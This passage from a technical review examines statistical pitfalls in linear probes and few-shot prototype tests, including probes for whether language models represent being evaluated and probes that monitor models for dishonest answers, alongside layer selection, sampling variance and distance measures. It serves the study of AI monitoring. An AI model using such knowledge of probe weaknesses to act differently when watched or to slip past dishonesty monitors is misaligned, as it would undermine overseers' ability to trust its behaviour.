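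The direction clearly beats both surface features, but each feature is a single number, and a classifier that combined length, formatting and vocabulary might do better. In the same study, a direction built from true-or-false questions about facts, with no mention of testing, reached 0.795 on the same prompts. That result is harder to reconcile with a representation specific to evaluation.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* raises the same problem for published work more generally. Surface form largely predicts the labels in published test sets, and the paper found that a direction designed to carry no information about evaluation still recovered much of each published score. Heidari and colleagues argue that their direction is unlikely to reflect surface features, because the prompts in each pair match in style, length and topic. But they acknowledge that their test prompts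 do not match in these respects.

A better test set would separate purpose from format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) uses a two-by-two design, with evaluation and deployment prompts in both a rigid benchmark format and a casual one. The benchmark-format deployment prompts are real user requests that a language model rewrote as benchmark questions, and the casual evaluation prompts come from a dialogue dataset. A direction that represents purpose should separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts within each format.

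The choice of token caused further problems with Nemotron, the largest of the six models that Heidari and colleagues tested. At the last token of the prompt, its AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers but near chance afterwards, while the AUROC for the other five models peaked in later layers. When the researchers then averaged Nemotron's scores over all tokens, the AUROC was about 0.3, below chance, from the middle layers onward. Because the score is linear, averaging the scores is the same as scoring the average activation.

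An AUROC of 0.3 means that the direction separates the prompts fairly well but ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing the direction would give 0.7, but a researcher would need labels from the new dataset to know that. The threshold had been set on two other benchmarks, of mathematics and factual questions, and it classified less than half of the MASK prompts correctly. The token-average result supports the claim that something in the middle layers differs between the two kinds of prompt, but not the claim that the direction represents evaluation, because its sign depends on the benchmark.

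The models' responses did not independently confirm the probe's AUROC of 0.7 either. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how clearly responses to 1,000 MASK prompts showed awareness of being tested. For every model, at least 93.9% of responses were rated zero. The correlation between the rating and the probe score never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models the highest correlation was lower than a random direction's. However, a model could represent something without mentioning it, and ratings that are nearly all zero leave little variation to predict.

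### Where class means lose: conflicting instructions

A model's next action is a more reliable label for its state. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models two incompatible instructions, such as "answer in JSON" (a structured data format) and "answer in plain English". One was in the system prompt, which carries a developer's standing instructions, and the other was in the user's message. A program checked which instruction the response followed. The benchmark has 41 such conflicts, with several wordings of each.

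For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers selected 5,000 trials, half won by each side, and used activations at the last token before the response. They compared ordinary class means with class means whitened by the within-class covariance and with logistic regression. Their baseline was a classifier that received no activations, only the identity of the conflict, the two styles of wording, and which instruction was in the system prompt. The balanced accuracies, each at its best layer, were as follows:

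| Model | Class means | Whitened class means | Logistic regression | Surface features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 97% | 92% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 95% | 89% | 75% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 93% | 86% | 77% |

The 81% score for class means is less impressive than it looks, because the surface features in the last column do as well. They do so because a model tends to follow the same instruction each time a particular conflict occurs. Suppose it follows the system prompt in 80% of trials for half of the conflicts and in 20% for the other half. The two outcomes are then equally common overall, but anyone who knows which conflict is present can predict the outcome 80% of the time.

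The large advantage of whitening fits the theory of signal-noise overlap. The 41 conflicts cover subjects as different as language, tense and emoji, so activations vary greatly even among examples with the same outcome. In Llama, Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that the main remaining variation was partly aligned with the class-mean direction, but not with the other two directions. The whitened direction was nearly perpendicular to the class-mean direction, with an average absolute cosine of 0.02 across layers. The researchers also had 5,000 examples to estimate the covariance used for whitening.

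The whitened score of 97% is 17 points above the surface baseline, and shuffling the labels reduced accuracy to about 50%. But results from the other models suggest that much of the accuracy comes from recognising particular instructions. Whitened means fitted to one category of conflict and tested on another averaged 50% accuracy in Qwen and 56% in gpt-oss, compared with 68% and 65% within a category. For grammaticality, by contrast, a direction from one kind of error often worked on others.

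Whitened means were also accurate when fitted and tested at the last token of the system prompt, before the model had processed the user's message. An activation at that point can reflect which instruction the system prompt contains, which already predicts the likely winner of the conflict, but it cannot reflect how the model resolves the conflict.

The Qwen score of 95% comes from the last token of the response, after the model has followed one instruction or the other. The Llama score comes from before the response begins, so it is better evidence that the model represents the outcome in advance.

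### Where class means transfer better: medical answers

Logistic regression can lose its advantage when the test examples differ from those used for fitting. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) paired each of 500 medical exam questions with its correct answer and a wrong one, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite them in four styles. For example, a textbook question about the usual cause of right-sided heart failure became "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" in the style of a clinical note.

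Mishra and colleagues fitted probes to 800 textbook-style statements about 400 of the questions. They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC at each model's best layer for textbook style:

| Style of the test statements | Class means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.754 | 0.776 |
| Patient's question | 0.723 | 0.737 |
| Colloquial | 0.690 | 0.699 |
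| Clinical note | 0.731 | 0.673 |

The textbook row uses only new questions, while the other rows also include questions from the fitting set, rewritten in the new style. On new questions alone, class means were ahead by 0.070 on clinical notes, the style least like the textbook, and were ahead in all four models.

The same pattern was stronger in activations at the first token of the answer. Logistic regression scored 0.072 higher than class means on textbook statements but 0.118 lower on clinical notes. Class means therefore have an advantage only when the style changes a lot. Both methods averaged about 0.68 across the three unfamiliar styles when tested only on new questions.

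The penalty on large weights in logistic regression seems likely to reduce overfitting to the textbook examples, although Mishra and colleagues suggest the opposite. As the penalty grows, the fitted weights turn towards the difference between the class means, so a stronger penalty should make logistic regression behave more like the class-mean method. With 800 statements and 2,304 to 4,096 coordinates, a weakly penalised regression can fit accidental details of textbook prose that do not occur in clinical shorthand. The class-mean method cannot adjust its weights to fit such details, but it can still pick up any that differ on average between the classes. The study did not vary the penalty, so this explanation is untested.

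The prompt asked the model whether the answer was correct, so correctness is not strictly a hidden attribute here. In the two larger models, the probability assigned to "Yes" ranked answers about as well as the logistic probe did. The probe may mostly detect the reply the model is about to give.

The probe could also have used length as a clue, since Claude tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones. Word count alone gave an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.77 on the rewritten statements. The researchers also tested the logistic probe on 84 patients' questions from Reddit, with correct and wrong answers of nearly equal length. Its AUROC was still 0.695 and 0.680 on the two larger models, but only 0.606 and 0.542 on the smaller ones. Length therefore can't explain the whole result, at least in the larger models.

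The logistic probe's performance fell more when the exam changed than when the style changed. On questions from an Indian medical entrance exam, its AUROC fell by 0.21, to 0.56. Rewriting those questions in the format of the original exam made no difference. The researchers did not report results for class means on this test, so the advantage class means had on clinical notes may not extend to new datasets.

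### Choosing the layer on the test data

Only one of these studies comes close to a few-shot test, and most chose the layer by its score on labelled test data:

| Study | Examples used for the direction | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Heidari and colleagues | 16 pairs | Best on the test prompts |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 203 entries | Best on the dataset that gave the 0.816 |
| Mishra and colleagues | 800 statements | Best on the test statements |
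| Li and Kim | 1,600 sentences | Final layer, fixed in advance |
| Balp-Straffon and colleagues | 5,000 trials | Highest reported accuracy |

Even the 16-pair test used far more than 32 labels in total, because finding the best layer required labelled test prompts.

Taking the best score from many layers raises the result even when the activations contain nothing relevant. With 100 positives and 100 negatives, the AUROC of an uninformative direction has a standard deviation of about 0.04 around 0.5. The highest AUROC would average 0.57 across 16 independent layers and 0.60 across 80. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the increase is usually smaller in practice.

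Choosing the best layer raised the AUROC even when Mishra and colleagues shuffled the labels. The average over all layers was 0.488, about what chance would give, but the best layer for each combination of model and style averaged 0.56 and reached 0.622. A best-layer score should therefore be compared with the best-layer score under shuffled labels. An AUROC of 0.6 is then weak evidence, while the 0.816 that Nguyen and colleagues found is too high for layer selection alone to explain.

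Choosing the best layer separately for each style can also hide a probe's failure to transfer. When Mishra and colleagues chose layers this way, the logistic probe lost 0.095 on average outside the textbook style. When they chose one layer using only textbook statements, it lost 0.160. The larger loss is the one to expect when applying a probe to a new style without labels, because the best layer for that style can't be identified without them.

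The usual remedy is to choose the layer on a separate set of labelled examples. With only ten labels, none can be set aside for this, so it is safer to fix the layer and token in advance, as Li and Kim did, and accept that another layer might have given a higher score.

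## Repeated draws: how much the score depends on the examples

Two researchers who test the same model at the same layer and token can still get different scores because they draw different examples. Few-shot researchers usually run hundreds of episodes, each with a new draw, and report the average score with a margin of error. The score from a single draw can fall far outside that margin, and the margin is too narrow if the episodes keep reusing a small pool of labelled examples.

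### Four sources of variation

The support examples determine the prototypes, so each new draw moves both prototypes and the boundary between them.

The choice of queries also adds noise. If a rule is right 80% of the time, its scores on random sets of 30 queries have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/30), or about 7 percentage points, even if the prototypes never change. Using more queries per episode reduces this noise but not the variation due to the support examples.

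An average over several attributes depends on which attributes were chosen. Ren and colleagues used 13 test attributes for faces, such as hats and narrow eyes. Running thousands of episodes can give a precise average for those 13, but a claim about facial attributes in general still rests on a sample of 13.

The encoder's training is also random. It starts from random weights, and a second run with a different seed could arrange the same attributes differently. This variation doesn't matter for a conclusion about one released model, but a conclusion about an architecture or a training method requires several trained copies, because episodes run on one copy can't show how much the copies differ.

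### Best and worst support sets

Fu, Cao and Wu (2022), in *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition*, plotted the scores of 500 episodes on miniImageNet, with five classes and one example of each. The average was 69.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68.1% to 69.9%. The worst episode scored 37.3% and the best nearly 100%. The interval is narrow because it describes the average of 500 episodes. The standard deviation of a single episode is the half-width of the interval times the square root of the number of episodes, divided by 1.96, which here is about 10 points.

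If each episode had the usual 15 queries per class, the random choice of queries explains at most about a quarter of the variance. The rest comes from which classes and support images are drawn. A test for one hidden attribute always uses the same two classes, so its scores may vary less.

A margin can be small simply because the researchers ran many episodes. Fu and colleagues list one method with a margin of ±0.18 points and another with ±0.79, although scores on single episodes varied about equally for both, with standard deviations of 9.2 and 9.9 points. The margins imply about 10,000 episodes for the first method and 600 for the second.

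Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, searched for the extremes deliberately. They had 400 candidate support images per class. Their program replaced one support image at a time with whichever candidate lowered accuracy the most, and a second search looked for the highest accuracy. For prototypical networks on CIFAR-FS, a benchmark of small photographs, they found the following accuracies, where guessing would score 20%:

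| Shots | Worst set found | Average | Best set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 64% | 85% |
| 5 | 18% | 80% | 90% |
| 10 | 27% | 83% | 91% |

Random draws would rarely be this bad, because the search used the query labels to pick the worst images. But the images it picked were correctly labelled and mostly looked ordinary. In one task, single support images chosen this way gave 2.9% accuracy with a max-margin classifier, while a linear classifier fitted to all 400 images per class scored 94.3% on the same embeddings. A low score from a single draw is weak evidence that an encoder lacks an attribute.

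Scores fall below chance when the support examples put the prototypes in the wrong order. Suppose the positive class has a mean of 1 on a single coordinate, the negative class has a mean of −1, and each has a standard deviation of 1. In 8% of 1-shot draws, the positive support example has a lower value than the negative one. The rule then works backwards and can score as low as 16%, although the average over all draws is 75%. With five examples per class, the prototypes are reversed in fewer than one in a thousand draws.

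### What the margin of error covers

The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the episode scores, divided by the square root of the number of episodes. This formula assumes that the episodes are independent. In *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when episodes are not independent.

One of their datasets, DTD, has 840 test photographs of textures. An episode with five classes, each with five support examples and 15 queries, needs 100 photographs, so 600 episodes use each photograph about 71 times on average. With CLIP embeddings and logistic regression, the result was 79.6% ± 0.5. When the researchers used each photograph at most once, they had enough for only eight episodes, and the result was 84.0% ± 4.5.

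The narrow margin covers only new episodes drawn from the same 840 photographs, while the wide one also allows for new photographs, which is usually what a reader wants to know. The difference between the margins depends on the size of the dataset. For Quickdraw, with 7.7 million drawings, avoiding reuse gave the narrower margin (±0.4 against ±0.7), because the researchers could run far more than 600 episodes without repeating a drawing.

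Tests for hidden attributes often have even less data than DTD. A researcher can draw 10,000 different episodes from 40 labelled photographs, 20 per class. If the scores average 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the formula gives a margin of ±0.2 points. But if the rule classifies each photograph nearly the same way regardless of the support set, the score is based on only 40 independent observations, and the margin is about ±12 points.

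If episodes share no examples, adding queries makes each episode's score less noisy but leaves data for fewer episodes. Lafargue and colleagues found that the margin was narrowest with about one query per class at one shot, five at five shots and seven at ten shots. With 100 labelled examples per class, using five support examples and five queries per class would allow ten separate episodes. If their scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the margin is ±9 points, based on Student's t-distribution to allow for the small number of episodes.

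Comparing two methods on the same episodes can be more precise, because a difficult episode tends to lower both scores. On a dataset of traffic signs, the scores of two methods had a correlation of 0.675. At that correlation, if the scores are equally variable, comparing the methods episode by episode makes the margin on their difference 43% narrower than using separate episodes for each. When episodes did not reuse examples, these paired tests gave a conclusive result in 94 of 135 comparisons, while checking only whether the two intervals overlapped did so in 57.

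On the traffic signs, class means on CLIP embeddings were significantly less accurate than a fine-tuned DINO encoder when episodes reused images, but significantly more accurate in the paired test without reuse. Lafargue and colleagues attribute this reversal to the particular dataset favouring one method. Another possible reason is that sampling without reuse draws more episodes from the larger classes, since the smaller ones run out first. That would also explain why CLIP's accuracy with logistic regression fell from 83% to 77% on this dataset, a change much larger than either margin.

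### When noise fills 1,000 dimensions

Averaging over episodes can also hide that every support set is too small. Suppose the class means are 2 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 1 in each of 1,000 dimensions. With exact means, the boundary is one standard deviation from each mean, so the accuracy is 84%.

With n support examples per class, the error in each coordinate of a prototype has a variance of 1/n, and the error in the difference between the prototypes has a variance of 2/n. Over 1,000 coordinates, the squared errors add up to about 2,000/n. At five shots this is 400, while the squared distance between the true means is only 4. The estimated direction is therefore mostly noise. Its angle θ to the true direction is given by

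cos θ ≈ 2/√(4 + 2,000/n).

Measured along the estimated direction, each class mean is only cos θ standard deviations from the midpoint. The accuracy is therefore close to the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below cos θ. Allowing for the small error in the midpoint as well gives:

| Shots | Angle from the true direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87° | 51% |
| 5 | 84° | 54% |
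| 50 | 72° | 62% |
| 500 | 45° | 76% |
| 5,000 | 18° | 83% |
| Exact means | 0° | 84% |

Repeating the 5-shot test would not reveal that its score is 30 points too low. With unlimited queries, the average accuracy on the two classes would have a standard deviation of only about 1 point between draws, because every support set is about equally noisy. Only a test with more shots would reveal the error.

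Accuracy on each class is much less stable. A typical error in the threshold gives 66% on one class and 41% on the other. *Knowledge Fermentation* notes that a classifier's offsets, which set its thresholds, are mostly noise when embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and each class has fewer than ten examples. Its method removes the offsets by scaling the embeddings to the same length.

These results are consistent with Sorscher and colleagues' finding that high dimension helps few-shot tests, because that benefit holds only when the total variance is fixed.

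With the class means still 2 apart and unit variance in each dimension, 5-shot accuracy is about 75% in ten dimensions and 54% in 1,000. But if the total variance of the ten-dimensional case, 10, is spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, the standard deviation in each is only 0.1 and accuracy is almost 100%.

Real embeddings may have many coordinates but vary mainly along a few directions. Sorscher and colleagues estimated that object categories in ResNet50's 2,048-coordinate embeddings had an effective dimension of about 35. So the number of coordinates alone doesn't determine how many examples a test needs.

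In *Diffusion Model Attribution via Spectral Coupling of Denoiser Responses*, Meshram and Chandrasekaran (2026) tried to distinguish two nearly identical image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, using 192 numbers that describe how each one removes noise from an image. A linear classifier was 98.5% accurate, but a nearest-neighbour rule scored only 56.1%. They conclude that the class means are well separated while individual examples overlap. A 1-shot prototype test would probably do poorly here because it also compares a query with single examples.

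Extra support examples help less if they resemble one another, as frames of one video do. *Robust Prototypical Networks for Few-Shot Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2026) gives a formula for this. If σ² is the variance of single examples and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean is

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

As n grows, this approaches σ²ρ rather than zero. With a correlation of 0.1, even unlimited examples are no better than ten independent ones.

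### Few positives and many negatives

Sometimes only one class is scarce. A developer who monitors a language model for dishonesty may have a handful of confirmed cases and thousands of ordinary responses. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether the extra negative examples help.

They trained probes to detect spam emails from Gemma-2-9b's activations and dishonest answers from those of Llama-3.3-70B. In one condition, the probes received equal numbers of positives and negatives. In the other, they received the same positives with 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for honesty. The researchers repeated this with ten random seeds, which changed the division of the data but not the language model. The test sets were balanced. The extra negatives raised the AUROC by these amounts:

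| Task | 1–10 positives | 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| Honesty | 0.055 | 0.007 |

These are averages over the five probes with the highest AUROC. One of the probes tested, which is close to a prototype test, averages the activations of each class and scores a new input by its cosine similarity to the positive mean minus that to the negative mean. The paper plots this probe's results separately but gives no figure for its gain, so the averages may not apply to it.

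A similar pattern follows from the arithmetic of class means. If the classes vary equally, the squared error in the direction between the means is proportional to 1/n₊ + 1/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With five of each, this sum is 0.4. Raising the negatives to 1,750 lowers it to about 0.2, the same as using ten of each. Adding any number of negatives therefore reduces the error by no more than doubling both classes would, and doubling matters little once the means are accurate.

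Extra negatives can also ruin the threshold of the nearest-prototype rule. In the 1,000-dimension example, going from five negatives to 1,750 raises the AUROC from 0.556 to 0.578. However, the positive prototype is still at a squared distance of about 200 from its true mean, while the negative prototype is at less than 1 from its own. Almost every query of either class is then nearer the negative prototype, so the rule labels almost everything negative and gets 50% right on balanced queries.

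Unequal spread causes a similar bias, but unequal numbers of support examples cause this one even when the classes have the same spread. The simplest remedy is to use support sets of equal size. To keep all the negatives, a researcher can instead estimate each class's total variance v from its n support examples and subtract v/n from the squared distance to its prototype, which removes the bias on average.

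The same bias can affect leave-one-out testing, in which a researcher holds out one example at a time and uses the others as the support set. With five examples per class, the held-out example's own class has four left and the other class has five. If the embeddings vary equally in 1,000 dimensions and contain no information about the attribute, the rule is right only 13% of the time. Holding out one example from each class at the same time keeps the class sizes equal and removes this bias.

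Imitation examples are a poor substitute for real ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o-mini write spam emails based on the real positives. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.026, but the cosine probe became much worse as the number of imitations grew. They suggest the imitations were too similar to one another and shifted the class mean.

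Imbalanced queries need to be scored by balanced accuracy instead of plain accuracy. If nine queries in ten are negative, a rule that labels everything negative is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%.

### Testing against shuffled labels

A permutation test estimates how often a score as high as the observed one would arise by chance. The researcher shuffles the labels, reruns the test and records the score, then repeats this B times. The p-value is

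p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one)/(1 + B).

If 30 of 1,000 shuffled scores reach the real score, p is 31/1,001, or about 3%.

Every step that uses the labels, including the calculation of the prototypes, has to be repeated after each shuffle. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) examines a direction in language model activations that orders 75 social roles from small-scale to large-scale. The evidence for the order was strong when the labels were shuffled but the direction stayed fixed. It was weaker when the direction was rebuilt from the shuffled labels each time, because even a direction built from arbitrary labels can partly separate the examples used to build it.

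Choosing the best-scoring layer is another such step. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applies the same principle to a search over many features, comparing the largest observed difference with the largest difference in each shuffle. Settings chosen in advance can stay fixed across shuffles. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, refitted its classifiers to shuffled labels but kept the same penalty on large weights.

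Related examples need to stay together. Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, fitted linear classifiers to language model activations for 144 prompts based on 18 scenarios. In each of 1,000 shuffles, they drew one relabelling per scenario and applied it to all of that scenario's prompts. When the original analysis had chosen the penalty from the data, they chose it again in each shuffle.

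Grouping limits how small the p-value can be. Suppose all the photographs with glasses come from three photographers and all those without come from three others. There are only 20 ways to assign three of the six photographers to the positive class, so p can't fall below 5%, however many photographs each one took.

A low p-value shows that the embeddings are related to the labels, but the relation may be weak or indirect. For example, if the positive texts are longer, a probe that detects only length will pass the test, because shuffling the labels also breaks their link to length.

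### A procedure for small labelled sets

1. Fix the layer, pooling rule and distance in advance. Divide the labelled examples into a support pool and a query pool, keeping related examples, such as photographs of one person, in the same pool.
2. Draw equal numbers of positives and negatives at several sizes, such as 1, 5, 20 and 100 shots. *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026) used nine sizes, from 2 to 512 examples in total, with 128 random draws at each. If accuracy is still rising at the largest size, a low score may only mean that there are too few labels.
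3. Make about 500 draws at each size, and score each one on the whole query pool. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, this gives the average for the pool to within ±0.9 points. More draws can't compensate for a small pool.
4. Report the mean balanced accuracy, the accuracy on each class and the AUROC. Also report the score that 95% of draws exceed. It is easier to compare between studies than the worst score, which tends to fall as the number of draws rises.
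5. Calculate the confidence interval with a bootstrap. Resample each pool with replacement, repeat the draws, and record the new average. After about 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages is the interval. Resample related examples as a group, as Kong and Li did with pairs of prompts. Resample the two pools separately so that no example is in both the support set and the query set.
6. Run at least 1,000 label shuffles, repeating every choice that used the labels.

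If the support set is fixed, only the queries vary, and a Wilson interval is suitable as long as they are independent. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) uses this interval for the rates of different responses by language models. A Wilson interval stays between 0% and 100%, and it has some width even when every answer is correct. For 19 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 76% to 99%, while the usual formula gives an upper limit of 105%.

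Ten labelled examples in total are too few to split into separate pools. The researcher can still hold out one positive and one negative at a time, but the result will be very uncertain. Even with ten independent queries, eight correct answers would give a Wilson interval from 49% to 94%, which doesn't rule out guessing.

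## Comparisons of distances: Euclidean, cosine and whitened

Two researchers who use the same layer, support set and queries can still report different scores if they measure distance differently. The usual choices are squared Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and Mahalanobis distance. The choice changes accuracy by 15 points for some encoders and hardly at all for others.

### Four rules

In the formulas below, u = p/‖p‖ is the prototype p scaled to length 1, and Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair of coordinates.

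The *squared Euclidean distance* between an embedding x and a prototype p is ‖x − p‖², and x is assigned to the class whose prototype is closer. This suits classes that form round clouds of equal width, but it doesn't account for embeddings varying more in some directions than in others.

*Cosine similarity* assigns a query x to the prototype p with the larger x·p/(‖x‖‖p‖), the cosine of the angle between them at the origin. It suits classes that lie in different directions from the origin. It ignores vector length, so it works best when length reflects something irrelevant to the attribute.

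*Dot product with unit-length prototypes* picks the class with the larger x·u. It assigns the same labels as cosine similarity, which only divides both scores by the query's length. The two rules can still differ in AUROC, because the dot product gives long queries more extreme scores.

With *squared Mahalanobis distance*, the probe assigns x to the class whose prototype p gives the smaller (x − p)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − p). This suits classes that are stretched in the same way, but it doesn't account for differences between their shapes.

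Paeedeh, Pratama and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Coalescent Projections and Latent Space Reservation*, spell out why Mahalanobis distance is Euclidean distance in a transformed space. Factor the inverse covariance as Σ⁻¹ = GᵀG. Then

(x − p)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − p) = ‖Gx − Gp‖².

Multiplying every embedding by G whitens the space, and the ordinary nearest-prototype rule does the rest.

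All four rules are linear. The Euclidean and Mahalanobis boundaries pass through the midpoint between the prototypes, while the other two pass through the origin.

### An example in which they disagree

Suppose the prototypes are (10, 1) and (5, −0.2), and the query is (9, 0). For the Mahalanobis rule, suppose also that the coordinates are uncorrelated within each class, with a variance of 4 on the first and 0.04 on the second.

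| Rule | Prototype (10, 1) | Prototype (5, −0.2) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean distance | 2 | 16.04 | First |
| Cosine similarity | 0.9950 | 0.9992 | Second |
| Dot product, unit-length prototypes | 8.96 | 8.99 | Second |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 25.25 | 5 | Second |
| Cosine after subtracting the midpoint | 0.88 | −0.88 | First |

Euclidean distance assigns the query to the first prototype, which is much closer, but cosine distance assigns it to the second, because its angle to the query is smaller (2.3° against 5.7°). Mahalanobis distance also assigns it to the second, because on the second coordinate, where the classes vary little, the query is five standard deviations from the first prototype and only one from the second. If the classes varied equally in every direction, Mahalanobis distance would give the same result as Euclidean distance.

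Subtracting the midpoint, (7.5, 0.4), from all three points turns the prototypes into opposite vectors of equal length. Cosine similarity then assigns the query to the prototype on its side of the midpoint, as Euclidean distance does. This holds for any two prototypes, so in a yes-or-no test the choice between the two measures affects the labels only if the embeddings are centred somewhere else.

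Cosine similarity depends on the location of the origin, which matters because many encoders add a large shared offset to every embedding. When the offset is much longer than the differences between embeddings, the angle between two embeddings is roughly their distance perpendicular to the offset, divided by the offset's length. Uncentred cosine then behaves like Euclidean distance that ignores the offset's direction. If the classes differ only along that direction, as with prototypes at (110, 0) and (100, 0), cosine can't distinguish them.

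Centring works only if support examples and queries share the same offset. In *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse what happens when a vector Δ shifts both prototypes but not the queries. The Euclidean rule then gives each query x the label it would otherwise have given x − Δ, so only the part of Δ along the line between the prototypes matters. In encoders trained on images and captions, the shift between text and image embeddings is about as long as the embeddings themselves. Its squared cosine with the directions between classes averaged 0.001 to 0.003, about what a random direction in 512 dimensions would give. A shift between artificial prompts and real conversations may not be as harmless.

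### The better distance depends on the training

Snell and colleagues trained prototypical networks with each distance and found Euclidean distance substantially more accurate than cosine on miniImageNet. They suspected the main reason was that cosine distance is not a Bregman divergence. But they trained each encoder with the same distance they used to test it, so their result reflects the distance's effect on training as much as on testing.

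Wang and colleagues found the opposite for encoders trained as ordinary classifiers. They compared raw embeddings, embeddings scaled to length 1, and embeddings centred on the mean of the training data and then scaled. They used Euclidean distance throughout, but in a 1-shot test on unit-length embeddings it gives the same labels as cosine. With five classes from miniImageNet, the accuracies were:

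| Encoder | Shots | Raw | Scaled | Centred and scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network, ordinary training | 1 | 33.2% | 48.1% | 49.7% |
| Four-layer network, ordinary training | 5 | 63.3% | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| Four-layer network, prototypical training | 1 | 49.6% | 49.6% | 50.1% |
| Four-layer network, prototypical training | 5 | 67.8% | 67.8% | 68.5% |
| Wide residual network, ordinary training | 1 | 57.3% | 61.2% | 63.5% |
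| Wide residual network, ordinary training | 5 | 79.0% | 81.0% | 80.3% |

Scaling raised the small classifier's 1-shot accuracy by 15 points but did not improve the same architecture trained with Euclidean distance. Most of prototypical training's large 1-shot advantage under raw Euclidean distance disappears after scaling, so using that distance alone would overstate how much the training improves the embeddings.

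### Why length matters most with few examples

The Euclidean rule scores each prototype by 2p·x − ‖p‖², so when two prototypes have the same dot product with x, the shorter one scores higher. In a 1-shot test, the prototypes may differ in length only because of which examples the researcher happened to draw.

Suppose embeddings have mean zero and variance 1 in each of 1,000 coordinates, and contain no information about the attribute. The squared length of a support example averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of 45. The squared lengths of two support examples typically differ by 63. With that difference, the shorter one is closer in Euclidean distance to 76% of queries, compared with half when the lengths are equal. Averaging several examples makes prototype lengths more stable, which may be why scaling improved Wang and colleagues' results less at five shots.

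In *Hubs and Hyperspheres*, Trosten, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) study the hubness problem, in which some points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of many others. Points near the mean of the data are most likely to be hubs. If a support example is a hub, many queries receive its label whatever their true class. They prove that hubs disappear if embeddings are spread evenly over a sphere centred on the origin. Scaling embeddings to length 1 puts them on such a sphere but does not spread them evenly. A large shared offset leaves them bunched on one side, which is a reason to centre them before scaling.

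Length can also carry irrelevant information. Huang and colleagues report that common words tend to have shorter embeddings in BERT. In their task of labelling names in text, average prototype length ranged from 7.25 to 17.13 across classes, so the Euclidean rule favoured classes made up of common words. They scaled the prototypes to length 1 and left the queries unchanged, which gives the dot-product rule above. Training the model as a prototypical network, without this scaling, also narrowed the range, to between 14.00 and 15.25.

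Unequal support sets and unequal spread bias cosine similarity too, as described earlier for Euclidean distance. If a class has mean μ and total variance v, the dot product between a new example and its class prototype averages ‖μ‖² for any number n of support examples. But the squared length of the prototype averages ‖μ‖² + v/n, so dividing by its length lowers the similarity more when n is small or v is large. In *Teaching Students to Stand on Their Own* (2026), similarity to five-image prototypes was 87% of the similarity to a more accurate mean for aircraft and 72% for dog breeds.

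### A few very large coordinates

In language models, one coordinate can contribute more to cosine similarity than hundreds of others combined. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each of 768 coordinates contributed to the cosine similarity of random pairs of words. In a later layer of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average similarity. In the final layer, the coordinate that contributed most had a mean value of 180, while the other coordinates averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

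The outlier coordinates were large and also varied a great deal. A large but constant coordinate would raise every similarity without greatly changing which pairs were most alike. When the researchers removed one coordinate from BERT's eleventh layer, the new similarities explained only 5% of the variance in the old ones. The researchers reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance.

The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not have a matching influence on the models' predictions, which the researchers tested by setting one coordinate at a time to zero and measuring how far the predicted word probabilities moved. These coordinates correlated with punctuation and with a token's position in the text. If the positive prompts in a test are longer than the negative ones, such a coordinate could separate the classes by length alone.

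An outlier coordinate unrelated to the attribute does not affect a Euclidean test with exact means, because both classes have the same mean on it. When the means are estimated from a few examples, it can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose the class means are 4 standard deviations apart on one coordinate, and a second, unrelated coordinate has ten times the standard deviation. Accuracy is 98% with exact means but only about 62% at five shots, because the two prototypes differ by chance on the second coordinate.

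Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each coordinate, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In their experiments, this brought cosine similarity closer to human judgements of word similarity. In the two-coordinate example, it raises 5-shot accuracy to about 94%. Standardising needs no labels and, for 512 coordinates, only 512 means and 512 standard deviations. But it treats each coordinate separately, so it can't cancel noise shared between coordinates, like that in the earlier brightness example.

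### Why whitening works in principle

Whitening deals with shared noise as well. For a classifier with weight vector w, define the separation as

m(w) = d·w / √(wᵀΣw),

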